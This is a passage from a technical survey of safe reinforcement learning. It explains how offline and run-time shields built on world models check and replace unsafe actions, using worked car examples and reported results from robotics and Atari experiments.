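where p ranges over all the probabilities that fit inside the intervals. The calculation thus assumes the worst about the environment and the best about the agent's later choices.

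Suppose holding speed leads to a crash with probability between 0.01 and 0.05, to a spot near the wall with probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and otherwise to a safe stop. From the spot near the wall, the worst-case probability of stopping safely is 0.9. The worst combination of probabilities is 0.05 for the crash, 0.4 for the spot near the wall and 0.55 for the safe stop. Q is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.55 = 0.91, so the worst-case probability of a violation is 9%.

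The third step permits an action only if this probability is below a threshold θ. The car may hold its speed if θ = 0.2 but not if θ = 0.05.

Finally, the method improves the policy that collected the data, called the baseline. It removes forbidden actions from the baseline and spreads their probability equally over the permitted ones. It then shifts probability towards the permitted actions with the highest estimated return, but keeps the baseline's probability for any action that appears too rarely in the data. This last rule comes from an existing algorithm, SPIBB. The "safe" in SPIBB's name means only that the new policy should perform about as well as the baseline or better, so if the baseline takes dangerous actions, the new policy can still take them under SPIBB alone.

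#### How the amount of data changes the verdict

For example, an action that either fails at once or reaches the target might have failed in 2 of 100 recorded attempts. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is √(ln 40/200), or about 0.136, so the upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.16. If the action failed in 200 of 10,000 attempts, the estimate is still 2%, but the margin shrinks to 0.014 and the upper bound to about 0.034. A shield with a 5% limit blocks the action in the first case and permits it in the second. The blocked action may be just as safe, but 100 attempts are too few to show that it meets the limit.

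Galesloot and colleagues use wider intervals than this. They want 90% confidence that all the intervals in the model are correct at once, so they divide the allowed error of 0.1 by the number of transitions. One of their test problems has up to 800 transitions (50 states, four actions per state and four possible outcomes per action), so the margin is about 0.22 for 100 samples and 0.022 for 10,000. The upper bounds in the example become 0.24 and 0.042. The verdicts stay the same, but the second action only just passes.

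They also centre each interval on an estimate that combines the counts with a prior assumption, instead of on the observed frequency. Hoeffding's inequality applies to observed frequencies, so the formal guarantee is slightly weaker than stated when data are scarce, unless the prior is flat.

#### The guarantee

Their main theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ for the model as a whole, that every permitted action is also safe in the real environment. An action is safe if some policy can then keep the probability of a violation at or below θ. The theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that meets this threshold. When this assumption failed in the experiments, the shield permitted the action that came closest to meeting the threshold and others nearly as good.

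This improves on the work of Thomas and colleagues, which assumed that the model was calibrated. Here, calibration comes from counting, with a stated confidence. However, the method requires the agent to meet the same states repeatedly, which doesn't happen with camera images.

The guarantee also doesn't account for risk that the agent has already taken. Suppose an action fails 4% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, with a completely safe alternative still available. A shield with accurate probabilities and a 5% limit would permit the action every time, but an agent that took it 20 times would have about a 56% chance of failing.

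#### Experiments

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on four problems, each with a negative reward for entering an unsafe state: randomly generated MDPs, a boat that earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a small Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. The threshold θ was 1% for Pacman and 20% for the others. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average return and the average of the worst ten runs.

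The shield helped most when data were scarce. In Pacman, the worst 1% of runs with the shield did better than the average run without it, at every dataset size. On the frozen lake with little data, neither kind of policy reached the goal, but the shielded ones stayed out of the holes while the unshielded ones fell in. With enough data, the two usually performed about equally well.

On some problems, the shielded baseline performed worse with more data. As the intervals narrowed, the fixed threshold allowed more risky actions. That threshold had worked for small datasets partly because wide intervals kept the agent cautious.

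This shield acts only during training. The finished policy gives forbidden actions zero probability, so a run-time shield using the same interval model and threshold would have nothing to block. The run-time shield is redundant here only because the training shield has already shaped the policy.

### When the data contain no failures

Offline datasets often lack the events a safe policy needs to avoid. If a supervisor stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something, the log ends in a state that looks safe, even though the robot could not have avoided the collision on its own. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that existing methods treat such states as safe. Their method, PROCO, uses a model to simulate the missing failures.

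PROCO first uses a language model to turn a written description of the hazard into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The program has to be stricter than the real rule. Xue and colleagues check that it catches every one of up to 100 real unsafe samples and rejects only a limited share of the safe data. PROCO then runs the policy in a learned model with some random noise and keeps the trajectories that end in a violation. It uses these to learn which states are irrecoverable, assuming the worst prediction in the model ensemble.

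The strict labels reduce the effect of model error. Xue and colleagues show that the error in judging an irrecoverable state can grow with the number of steps before the violation. In the running example, the irrecoverable car is 9 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and hits it after about 14 steps of full braking. If the program labels everything within 3 metres of the wall as unsafe, the model has to predict only about 8 steps to find the violation.

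PROCO was added to three existing offline algorithms and tested on 17 simulated tasks, after all violations had been removed from the training data. A normalised cost of 1 or less, meaning a total cost of at most 10 per episode, counted as safe. The reward scale runs from the lowest to the highest return in the original data.

| Algorithm | Safe tasks, without → with PROCO | Average cost | Average reward |
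|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 → 15 | 10.70 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 → 12 | 4.96 → 0.69 | 0.38 → 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 → 8 | 6.99 → 1.44 | 0.38 → 0.19 |

The large gain in safety came with a large loss of reward. On several tasks the safest version earned almost no reward, so part of its safety may come from doing very little. Model quality also mattered, since longer imagined trajectories made no clear difference on tasks with relatively accurate models but reduced safety on navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn.

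### Fine-tuning with new experience

A method can also start with a fixed dataset and then gather new data. *CAPSULE* (2026), for example, trains an ensemble of dynamics models offline and uses it to build a safety barrier for later online learning. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) transfers both a world model and a policy.

FOSP builds on SafeDreamer. During offline training, FOSP estimates the probability that the policy will stay safe from each latent state. The policy learns to imitate actions in the dataset, giving most weight to those with the highest expected reward when this probability is high, and to those with the lowest expected cost when it is low. Imitation keeps the policy close to behaviour in the model's training data.

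For fine-tuning, FOSP freezes this policy and trains a second one alongside it. At each step, both policies output an action, and FOSP picks one at random, with a higher probability for the action with more predicted reward and less predicted cost. The frozen policy resembles a backup policy, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because FOSP can still pick the riskier action.

Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five navigation tasks with camera images. Each dataset had 600 trajectories, 200 each from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. After offline training, FOSP had an average cost of 7.6 per episode and an average return of 11.1. After another 500,000 environment steps, the cost was 0.54 and the return 16.2. SafeDreamer, trained in the same two stages, had a cost of 7.8 after the first and 1.0 after the second. Most of the final safety of both methods therefore came from data collected in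 the second stage.

The mix of safe and unsafe data also affected safety. A policy trained on mostly safe data earned high rewards but often violated the constraints, while one trained on mostly unsafe data became too cautious to explore. Cao and colleagues attribute both results to the world model, which predicted costs poorly when the data were unbalanced.

They also trained a real robot arm to reach a target, then gave it obstacles and targets that were not in its training data. In 20 tests on each of three tasks, the offline policy collided 50%, 50% and 60% of the time. The collision rates were still 40% to 45% during brief fine-tuning, and fell to 20%, 30% and 20% afterward.

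### Training robots in imagined video

*SafeDojo* uses a fixed dataset to train vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that follow instructions. Its world model is Wan 2.2, a general video generator that the developers fine-tuned to predict what the camera will show after a given action. For each group of four tasks, they used 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of them with collisions.

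In SafeDojo, the policy outputs movements in blocks of eight steps, and a video model predicts the resulting frames. One network estimates from these frames whether the task is succeeding. Another uses the current latent state and the planned movements to estimate the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. A trajectory's risk score is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. SafeDojo compares 16 simulated trajectories from the same starting scene, reinforces those that score better than the group average, and adjusts the weight on the risk score with a Lagrange multiplier.

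The main measure was the share of attempts in which the robot arm finished its task without touching an obstacle. With obstacles near the target object, as in training, SafeDojo raised this share from the starting policy's 39% to 53%. The best competing method, SafeVLA, which uses constrained learning but no world model, reached 45%. With obstacles in new positions along the arm's path, SafeDojo and SafeVLA scored nearly the same, at 49.6% and 49.5%. On five tasks with real robot arms, SafeDojo's policies succeeded safely in 70% of attempts, although all its examples of collisions came from simulation.

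The comparison also included AEGIS, a run-time filter on the starting policy. With obstacles near the target, the filter reduced safe successes from 39% to 28.5%. The arm completed far fewer tasks with the filter, but 88% of those it completed were free of collisions, compared with 75% without the filter and 83% for SafeDojo. AEGIS doesn't use SafeDojo's world model, so the comparison didn't test whether a shield based on that model would help.

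SafeDojo has no uncertainty penalty. It limits the size of each policy update and makes only 20 to 100 of them, which probably gives the policy less opportunity to exploit errors in the predicted video. On one task, the rate of safe success was 36% when SafeDojo judged the danger of trajectories from predicted future states alone, and 48% when it used the current state and the proposed movements.

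The developers report a predicted cost of 0.101 for a selected policy, well below the limit of 0.2, but caution that this doesn't show the policy meets the original constraint in use. In simulated tests with obstacles near the target, about one in six successful attempts still included a collision.

### A warning with no fallback

Younger's method trains a world model offline but plans each action at run time. The model predicts the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planner requires that this distance, minus a safety margin, never shrinks by more than 5% in one step. A car 10 metres from the edge of the margin must still be at least 9.5 metres from it after the next step. To avoid overrating unfamiliar actions, the planner estimates long-term return only from actions in the dataset.

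Younger tested the planner on two simulated navigation tasks in which the first violation ended the episode. In the main comparison, 21% of episodes ended in a violation, compared with 25% for two planners that sampled many more action sequences, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easier task, widening the margin from zero to half a metre cut violations from 57% to 7%. On the harder task, violations fell from 37% to 13% with a margin of 10 or 20 centimetres, but rose to 43% at half a metre, when the planner more often found no plan that satisfied the constraint.

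For each planner, between 93% and 98% of violations came after the model had predicted that the plan would break the safety constraint. The planner carried out such plans anyway because it had no alternative, and Younger suggests using these predictions to trigger a fallback controller.

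## How does a shield use a model to check an action?

Younger's planner usually predicted its own violations but had no other action to take. A shield needs a test for the proposed action and a fallback if the action fails. The test relies on a model, which shields use in different ways. Some calculate the risk of every action before the agent starts, some simulate the proposed action at every step, and some use a network trained to estimate whether the agent can still avoid failure.

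### Calculating every risk in advance

A precomputed shield starts from a list of failure states and an abstract model with finitely many states. Könighofer and colleagues point out that this model can omit anything that doesn't affect safety. For a delivery drone, the model has to include the drone's position and the wind, but not the destination. The model can therefore be small enough to analyse exactly even when a model of the full task is not. Current methods can analyse models with billions of states.

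For each state s, the shield computes the lowest probability of failure within h steps that any policy could achieve:

x(s, h) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′, h − 1).

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The value x is always 1 in failure states, and x(s, 0) is 0 everywhere else. The sum for a single action is that action's risk, meaning the probability of failure if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits the action if this risk is at most a threshold ε. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h.

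Suppose a car moves towards a wall at one cell per step and can either hold its speed or brake. Braking stops it immediately with 90% probability; otherwise the car rolls on one cell. In the last cell before the wall, the lowest possible risk of a crash is 0.1. Two cells from the wall it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and three cells from the wall it is 0.001. With a threshold of ε = 0.05, the car can hold its speed three cells from the wall, because the risk in the next cell is 0.01. Two cells from the wall it has to brake, because the risk in the next cell is 0.1. If ε is lowered to 0.005, it has to brake one cell earlier.

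If the brakes fail two cells from the wall, the car rolls into the last cell, where even braking has a 10% risk, so no action meets the threshold. The shield then needs a fallback. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or whichever action has the lowest risk.

A shield can also give an absolute guarantee. For this, the model lists the possible outcomes of each action without probabilities, and the calculation treats the environment as an opponent that picks the worst one. The calculation starts with the failure states and repeatedly adds every state from which the opponent can force the agent into the growing set. When there are no more states to add, the agent can avoid failure from any state left over, whatever the environment does. A shield built this way can be far too cautious. If the car's brakes can fail at all, the worst case is that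 they fail every time, so the car is in danger whenever it moves.

#### How risk can add up

The probabilistic test ignores risks that the agent has already taken, a weakness it shares with the offline shield of Galesloot and colleagues. In a four-step example from Könighofer and colleagues, a shield with a 10% limit allows a 10% risk at every step, so the total chance of failing can reach 34%.

A shield that tracked past risks would avoid this, but Könighofer and colleagues note that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Forbidding the risky action outright works in this example, but in other problems a rule that strict would often leave no permitted action.

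#### Effects on learning

In one demonstration, Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package between buildings in a wind that blew it off course 5% of the time. The shields looked 20 steps ahead. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions. Thresholds of 3% and 5% also helped the drone learn faster and earn more reward than with no shield. A threshold of zero made it fly all the way around a building, which reduced its final reward.

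In another demonstration, a second drone tried to cause a collision. The shielded agent never collided and learned much faster than the unshielded agent, which eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about the same reward. The shield was nearly redundant by the end of training, but without it the agent had to learn from collisions.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates much of this process by generating the formal model from a simulated grid world. In a world with slippery ground and lava, shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept violations low. The unshielded agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

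#### Where the model comes from

These guarantees hold only relative to the model. A shield can keep an agent out of every state labelled "collision", but Könighofer and colleagues note that it cannot ensure that the vision system recognises an obstacle.

Precomputed shields usually need an engineer to supply the transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates a range for each probability from samples and assumes the worst values in those ranges, as the offline shield of Galesloot and colleagues does. It proves that, under that assumption, the shield allows exactly the policies that meet the safety threshold. This also prevents the problem of accumulated risk.

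*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that does not need a complete model. The shield uses safety judgements about single steps to learn to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely.

### Simulating the proposed action

A look-ahead shield checks only the agent's current state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and known exactly. The method also needs a backup policy and a set of invariant states, from which the backup policy can keep the agent safe forever. For the car, the backup policy could be full braking, and the invariant states could be those in which the car is parked.

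At each step, the shield simulates the learned policy's proposed action, followed by up to N steps of the backup policy. It accepts the action if the backup policy reaches an invariant state without passing through a failure. Otherwise, it discards the action and uses the backup policy for the current step.

Suppose the car is 10.5 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and the learned policy proposes to hold that speed for a tenth of a second. In the simulation, the car then brakes from 9.5 metres and hits the wall. The shield rejects the proposal and brakes immediately, which is early enough to stop the car half a metre from the wall. It returns control to the learned policy as soon as a proposed action passes the test, so the car doesn't have to stop completely.

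#### Why this is safe

Bastani calls a state recoverable if the backup policy can safely reach an invariant state from it within the simulation's horizon. Bastani proves by induction that the shield always keeps the agent in recoverable states.

The agent starts in an invariant state, which is recoverable by definition. If its current state is recoverable, there are two cases:

- The shield accepts the proposed action. It does this only after checking that the next state is recoverable.
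- The shield uses the backup policy. The current state is recoverable, so the backup policy has a safe path to an invariant state, and the next state is one step further along that path. If the agent is already in an invariant state, the backup policy keeps it in one.

The next state is recoverable in both cases, and no recoverable state is a failure, so the agent never fails.

The proof assumes nothing about the learned policy, which could be untrained or even malicious. It does require an exact model.

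The shield can also be too conservative, because whether a state is recoverable depends on the backup policy. If the car could swerve around an obstacle but the backup policy only brakes, the shield rejects actions that would require the car to swerve later. The recoverable states are only part of the largest safe set, and a better backup policy makes that part larger.

#### Building a backup policy

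Bastani builds the backup policy from two parts. An equilibrium policy keeps the robot safe near a resting point, such as standing upright. A recovery policy is meant to bring the robot to such a point from elsewhere. The recovery policy can be trained with reinforcement learning, because the shield simulates it before relying on it. If the simulated recovery fails, the shield rejects the proposed action.

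The equilibrium policy needs a stronger guarantee, because the simulation stops when this policy takes over. Some resting points are also unstable, such as that of a pole balanced on a cart, which falls at the slightest disturbance. For these cases, Bastani uses a standard feedback controller and computes a region around the resting point in which the controller is provably safe. The proof requires the equations of motion to be polynomials. Those of the cart and pole are not, so Bastani uses a polynomial approximation in the experiments. It is very accurate but weakens the formal guarantee.

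The experiments used a simulated cart that had to move right while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians of vertical. Bastani trained a policy on the known dynamics in 200-step episodes. In 200-step tests, this policy was completely safe without a shield, and adding one only reduced the distance the cart travelled. In 1,000-step tests, the unshielded policy spent almost no time in safe states, while the shielded one remained completely safe.

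The unshielded policy had learned behaviour that worked for 200 steps and failed later. Inaccurate dynamics didn't cause the failure, because the model was the same in both tests. This is direct evidence that an accurate model isn't enough to make a policy safe, although training with longer episodes might have fixed the problem.

### Looking ahead with a learned model

Bastani's method needs exact dynamics, which are rarely available for an agent that sees only images. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) instead uses a world model learned by DreamerV3. Its method, AMBS, requires someone to label which visited states are violations, but it learns everything else, including the backup policy.

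For each proposed action, AMBS samples m futures in the world model. Each future begins with that action and continues with the learned policy. AMBS accepts the action if the share of futures without a violation is at least 1 − Δ + ε, where Δ is the accepted probability of a violation and ε is an allowance for error in the estimate. Otherwise, it uses a second policy trained only to minimise violations.

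AMBS checks whether a simulated future is safe by adding up its predicted costs. A violation has a cost of C, discounted by γ for each step of delay, so a violation within T steps adds at least γ^(T−1)C to the total. If the predictions are right, a future with a lower total must be safe for T steps. To limit model error, AMBS simulates only 15 steps and uses a critic to estimate the cost of the next 15.

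Of the two look-ahead shields, Bastani's checks whether the car could still stop after the proposed action, and AMBS checks whether the car would crash if the learned policy kept driving. AMBS doesn't simulate its backup policy before handing over control, so it doesn't check whether that policy can prevent the crash.

This also makes AMBS a close test of the redundancy argument. If training had already made the policy safe in the same world model, AMBS would rarely intervene.

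#### How many samples are enough?

With a perfect model, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of futures needed to estimate the probability of staying safe to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ:

m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli reserve half of the allowed error for the model's mistakes. Replacing ε with ε/2 multiplies the number of samples by four:

m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ)/ε².

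The model also has to be accurate. In every state, the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each next state must add up to at most ε/n, where n is the number of steps the shield looks ahead. Over n steps, these errors can change the probability of a violation by at most ε/2.

In experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli set Δ to 0.1, ε to 0.09 and m to 512, and looked 30 steps ahead. AMBS therefore accepted an action only if at most 5 of the 512 sampled futures contained a violation. Their bound guarantees only about 75% confidence in each decision with 512 samples, and 95% would require 911 samples. The bound is a worst case, so the real confidence may be higher.

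The condition on the model is more demanding. With these settings, the model's predicted probabilities can be off by a total of only 0.003 at each step. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption "quite strong" and suggest that the model may need to be this accurate only in states relevant to safety. They show that DreamerV3's training objective pushes the error down, but doesn't guarantee that it becomes small enough.

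AMBS was tested on five Atari games with rules such as not crashing a car or running out of oxygen. The table compares it with ordinary DreamerV3 and a version that uses a Lagrange multiplier to penalise violations. The violation counts cover all 10 million training steps.

| Game | Violations: DreamerV3 | Violations: Lagrange | Violations: AMBS | Best score: DreamerV3 | Best score: AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
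| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

AMBS had the fewest violations of the three in every game, 21% to 97% fewer than ordinary DreamerV3. It also matched or greatly improved the best score, probably because avoiding danger helps a player to score in these games. However, each result comes from a single training run, and thousands of violations still occurred. Some of these are unavoidable because the shield's model and backup policy both start untrained.

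#### When the policy and the shield disagree

Safety and reward conflict more often in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) reports very uneven results there for the original version of AMBS, probably because the policy and the shield worked against each other. If the shortest route to a goal crosses a hazard, the policy proposes that route, the shield brakes, the policy proposes it again, and the robot never goes around. The policy learns only from reward, so it isn't trained to look for another route.

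Goodall and Belardinelli solved this by also training the policy to avoid violations. The simplest version subtracts predicted costs from predicted rewards. A second version reduces the learning signal from actions that would be dangerous even if the backup policy took over, and a third reduces it for imagined trajectories that contain a violation.

On the easiest task, these three versions had between 9,354 and 13,937 violations during the first million steps, while an unshielded DreamerV3 agent with a Lagrange multiplier had 24,996. Their average returns were 17.3 to 18.2, compared with 19.2 for the unshielded agent. On two harder tasks, they had roughly 40% to 60% fewer violations than the unshielded agent, but their returns were clearly lower. In a run of 10 million steps on the easiest task, the version with the simplest penalty became unstable, while the other two reached returns close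 to the unshielded agent's with less than half as many violations.

Here the shield worked well only after the policy had also learned about safety. The two complemented each other during training, and a safe policy did not simply replace the shield.

#### Choosing a better replacement

A shield that always falls back on the same action can keep an agent safe but prevent it from making progress. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses a learned model to choose a more useful replacement for an unsafe action. Dyna-Q, an algorithm for small, discrete problems, keeps a table of Q-values and updates it with both real and simulated steps.

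One shield checks whether the current policy stays safe for the next N steps. If it doesn't, the shield copies the Q-values of nearby states and updates the copies by simulating actions in the learned model, replacing each unsafe action with a safe one. The updated values reflect what the agent can achieve with the shield in place. The agent uses them to choose its next action, which the shield checks before the agent carries it out.

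The safety guarantee comes from a model, separate from the learned one, that lists every possible outcome of each action, and from a safety controller that an engineer provides. The agent can only carry out actions that this controller has verified, so it never violates the constraints if it starts in a state the controller covers. Because the guarantee doesn't depend on the learned model, errors in that model can lead to a poor route but not to a collision.

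Jin and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world and then placed new obstacles across its usual path. The agent hit an obstacle when it had no shield. A shield that replaced unsafe actions with stopping kept it safe, but it never reached the goal. The agent also got stuck under the predictive shield with N = 0, but with N = 1 it found a route that was on average 6% longer than the best one. Increasing N to 2 reduced the excess to 5% but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

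In a second test, a gate in the agent's path stayed closed until the third step. The agent with the stopping shield waited and then took the shortest route. Waiting was optimal only because the gate opened so soon. With N = 1, the predictive shield's route was 6% longer than the best one. In both tests, the shields had information about the change that the policy lacked, which explains part of their advantage.

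### Learning how close the agent is to failure

AMBS has to simulate hundreds of futures for every decision. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, replaces most of this computation with a value, computed in advance for each state, that shows whether failure is still avoidable. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this method to the latent states of a world model. A shield can then guard against failures that are hard to describe in equations, such as a robot spilling the contents of a bag.

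The method needs a function l(z) that is negative if the latent state z is a failure and positive otherwise. The value of a state is the lowest l that the agent will encounter from there if it always acts as safely as possible:

V(z) = min{l(z), max over a of V(z′)}.

Here z′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action a. The maximum picks the safest action, and the minimum preserves the worst moment of the trajectory, so nothing that happens later can cancel out a failure. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so high rewards can make up for low ones.

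For the car, l can be the distance d to the wall, negative beyond it. The value is V = d − v²/(2b), the gap that would remain after full braking. At 12 metres and 10 m/s with b = 5 m/s², V is 2 metres. At 9 metres and the same speed, V is −1 metre, although l is still 9, because the car would need one more metre to stop. The states with V ≥ 0 make up the largest safe set.

#### Training the value in imagination

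*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) describes how this works with a world model. The model learns from recorded trajectories in which each image is labeled by whether it shows a failure. A classifier learns to predict this label from the latent state and serves as l(z). Reinforcement learning on rollouts simulated by the world model then trains both V and a safe policy that chooses the action with the highest V(z′), so the shield doesn't need a separate backup policy.

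The training uses a discounted version of the equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ)l(z) + γ min{l(z), max over a of V(z′)},

where γ is slightly less than 1. The discount ensures that repeated updates converge to a single solution. As γ approaches 1, the equation approaches the original one.

Discounting also makes distant failures look less serious. Suppose the classifier gives 1 for safe states and −1 for failures. If a failure is unavoidable and k steps away, the equation gives V = 1 − 2γᵏ. The irrecoverable car from the running example, 9 metres from the wall, crashes after about 14 steps. With γ = 0.99, its value is −0.74, which correctly marks it as unsafe. With γ = 0.95, its value is 0.02, so a shield that flags only negative values would treat it as safe. Even with γ = 0.99, such a shield would miss unavoidable failures more than 68 steps away.

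#### The switching rule

At run time, the shield predicts the latent state z′ that the task policy's action would lead to. If V(z′) is above a threshold δ, it allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the safe policy. A positive δ adds a safety margin, which can partly offset the effect of discounting.

In the car example with exact values, suppose δ is 0.5 metres. At 12 metres, the shield would let the car hold its speed, because V would be 1 after the next step. At 11 metres, it would make the car brake, because holding speed for another step would reduce V to 0.

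This rule keeps the agent safe forever from any state in the largest safe set if the value function and dynamics are exact, δ is zero, and the shield also accepts values of exactly zero. The learned version has no such guarantee. Cao and Bansal (2026) warn in *When World Models Lie* that V can inherit the world model's errors. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) adds that the shield can distinguish only what the encoder keeps, so proving that a latent state is safe doesn't prove that the real system is.

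Learning V can introduce errors even when the dynamics are right. Agrawal and colleagues trained one shield on the true state of a simulated car and another on images. They started each shield's safe policy in 250 states from which it was possible to avoid an obstacle. The policy with the true state avoided it 96% of the time, and the one with images 91%. The true-state policy failed in the other 4% of runs because of imperfect learning, a problem that unshielded policies also have.

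Nakamura and colleagues tested their shield on a real robot arm picking up an open bag of Skittles. They report that the shield occasionally let one or two sweets fall out, which they attribute largely to the cameras not showing where the sweets were inside the bag. A more serious spill happened when neither camera could see the open end. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses the same approach to keep a walking Unitree G1 robot away from obstacles.

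Control barrier functions are another common basis for shields. The function is positive in safe states, and the shield limits how quickly its value can fall, much as Younger's 5% rule does.

#### Describing the failure with an image

A latent shield normally must be retrained if the definition of failure changes. AnySafe lets the user define failure at run time with an image. For example, a user could show a sweeping robot a picture of objects in one corner of a table, and the robot would keep objects out of that corner.

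AnySafe replaces the failure classifier with a measure of how similar the current latent state is to the user's image. The world model's latent states are poorly suited to this comparison, so an extra network learns to keep only the features relevant to the failure, such as the positions of objects. During training, AnySafe treats random images from the dataset as failures, which teaches V and the safe policy to handle many definitions of failure.

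The user also has to decide what counts as too similar. AnySafe sets the similarity threshold with conformal prediction, using pairs of images people have labelled as similar or different. With α = 0.1, the threshold is wide enough to recognise at least 90% of similar pairs. A smaller α makes the robot keep a greater distance. The guarantee applies to the similarity measure but not to V, so it does not cover the shield's decisions.

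In the simulated car task, AnySafe's safe policy avoided the chosen failure from 92% of starting states, about as often as a shield trained for one fixed obstacle. Removing the extra network lowered AnySafe's accuracy in telling safe states from unsafe ones from 94% to 76%, with both kinds of state weighted equally. On a real robot arm, AnySafe kept swept objects out of the chosen region more than 98% of the time.

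AnySafe works only with images similar to those in the world model's training data. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends the idea to failures described in words.

### What each shield needs in advance

| Shield | Dynamics | Failure set | Backup policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed (Könighofer and colleagues) | A finite model with probabilities or possible outcomes | A list of unsafe states | None for states with a permitted action; a simple fallback for the rest |
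| Model predictive (Bastani) | Exact equations without randomness | A list of unsafe states | Required, with states from which it is always safe; part of it can be learned |
| AMBS (Goodall and Belardinelli) | None; learned while acting | Labels for visited states | None; learned |
| Dyna-Q (Jin and colleagues) | All possible outcomes of each action | Safe states for each time step | A verified safety controller |
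| Latent reachability (Nakamura and colleagues) | None; learned from recorded trajectories | Labelled images | None; learned together with V |
| AnySafe (Agrawal and colleagues) | None; learned from recorded trajectories | An image at run time, plus similarity labels for training | None; learned together with V |

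## Would a shield add anything if the model were exactly right?

In one case the answer is provably no. Suppose the policy solves the hard-constrained problem exactly, so that it earns the highest expected return of all policies that never fail. Suppose also that the shield is perfect in the sense of Oh and colleagues. The proof that this shield does nothing takes three steps:

1. The agent starts in the largest safe set. From anywhere else, no policy can avoid failure with certainty.
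2. The policy takes only safe actions. An unsafe action has some chance of taking the agent out of the largest safe set, where no policy can rule out failure. A policy that took one would therefore fail with positive probability, which the hard constraint forbids.
3. A perfect shield leaves safe actions unchanged, so the agent behaves exactly as it would without the shield.

The proof requires the policy to be safe, but not to earn a high return. Optimisation matters because it is how training is supposed to make the policy safe. Thomas and colleagues showed that, with a large enough penalty for failure, the optimal policy in a deterministic environment takes only safe actions.

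The redundancy argument therefore has four premises:

- The model is exact.
- Training finds an exactly optimal policy.
- The problem has a hard constraint.
- The failure set contains everything that the agent has to avoid.

The rest of this section keeps the model exact and drops the other premises one at a time.

### A budget for failures

Suppose we replace the hard constraint with an expected-cost constraint of 0.01 failures per episode. The car can approach the wall carefully for a return of 10, or recklessly for a return of 12 and a certain crash. The best policy that meets the constraint is reckless in exactly 1% of episodes, for an average return of 10.02. The car therefore crashes in 1% of episodes, even though its model correctly predicts every crash.

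A perfect shield would stop the reckless runs and lower the average return to 10. It would add something because it would enforce a stricter requirement than the one the policy was trained on. If the engineer really accepts one crash in 100 episodes, the shield gives up 0.02 of average return for safety the engineer didn't require. If the engineer meant "never" and set that budget only for convenience, the shield enforces the intended requirement.

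*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller example. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or take an action that earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure one step later. The discount factor is γ = 0.1, and the discounted risk is limited to 0.01. A failure one step away counts as only 0.1 towards that limit, so the optimal policy takes the failing action 10% of the time.

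Their calculation treats this as a single choice, but in their diagram an agent that stays put faces the same choice again at the next step. A policy that takes the failing action with probability 1/11 at every step is certain to fail eventually, yet it still meets the limit because later failures hardly count.

The example also shows why a penalty is a poor way to enforce a budget. The best policy always fails if the penalty for failure is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of failing gives the same return, so training could produce any of them. Even if a method with a Lagrange multiplier finds the right penalty, the policy may still exceed the budget. This problem disappears under a hard constraint. Like Thomas and colleagues, Massiani and colleagues conclude that any large enough penalty makes the optimal policy safe, and they add that this policy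 also earns the highest return of all safe ones.

A hard constraint isn't always possible, even with an exact model. If another driver might hit the car anywhere, even when it is parked, the largest safe set is empty. A perfect shield can't exist either, because it would have no safe actions to output. Massiani and colleagues recommend a limit on risk for such problems.

### A policy that is only nearly optimal

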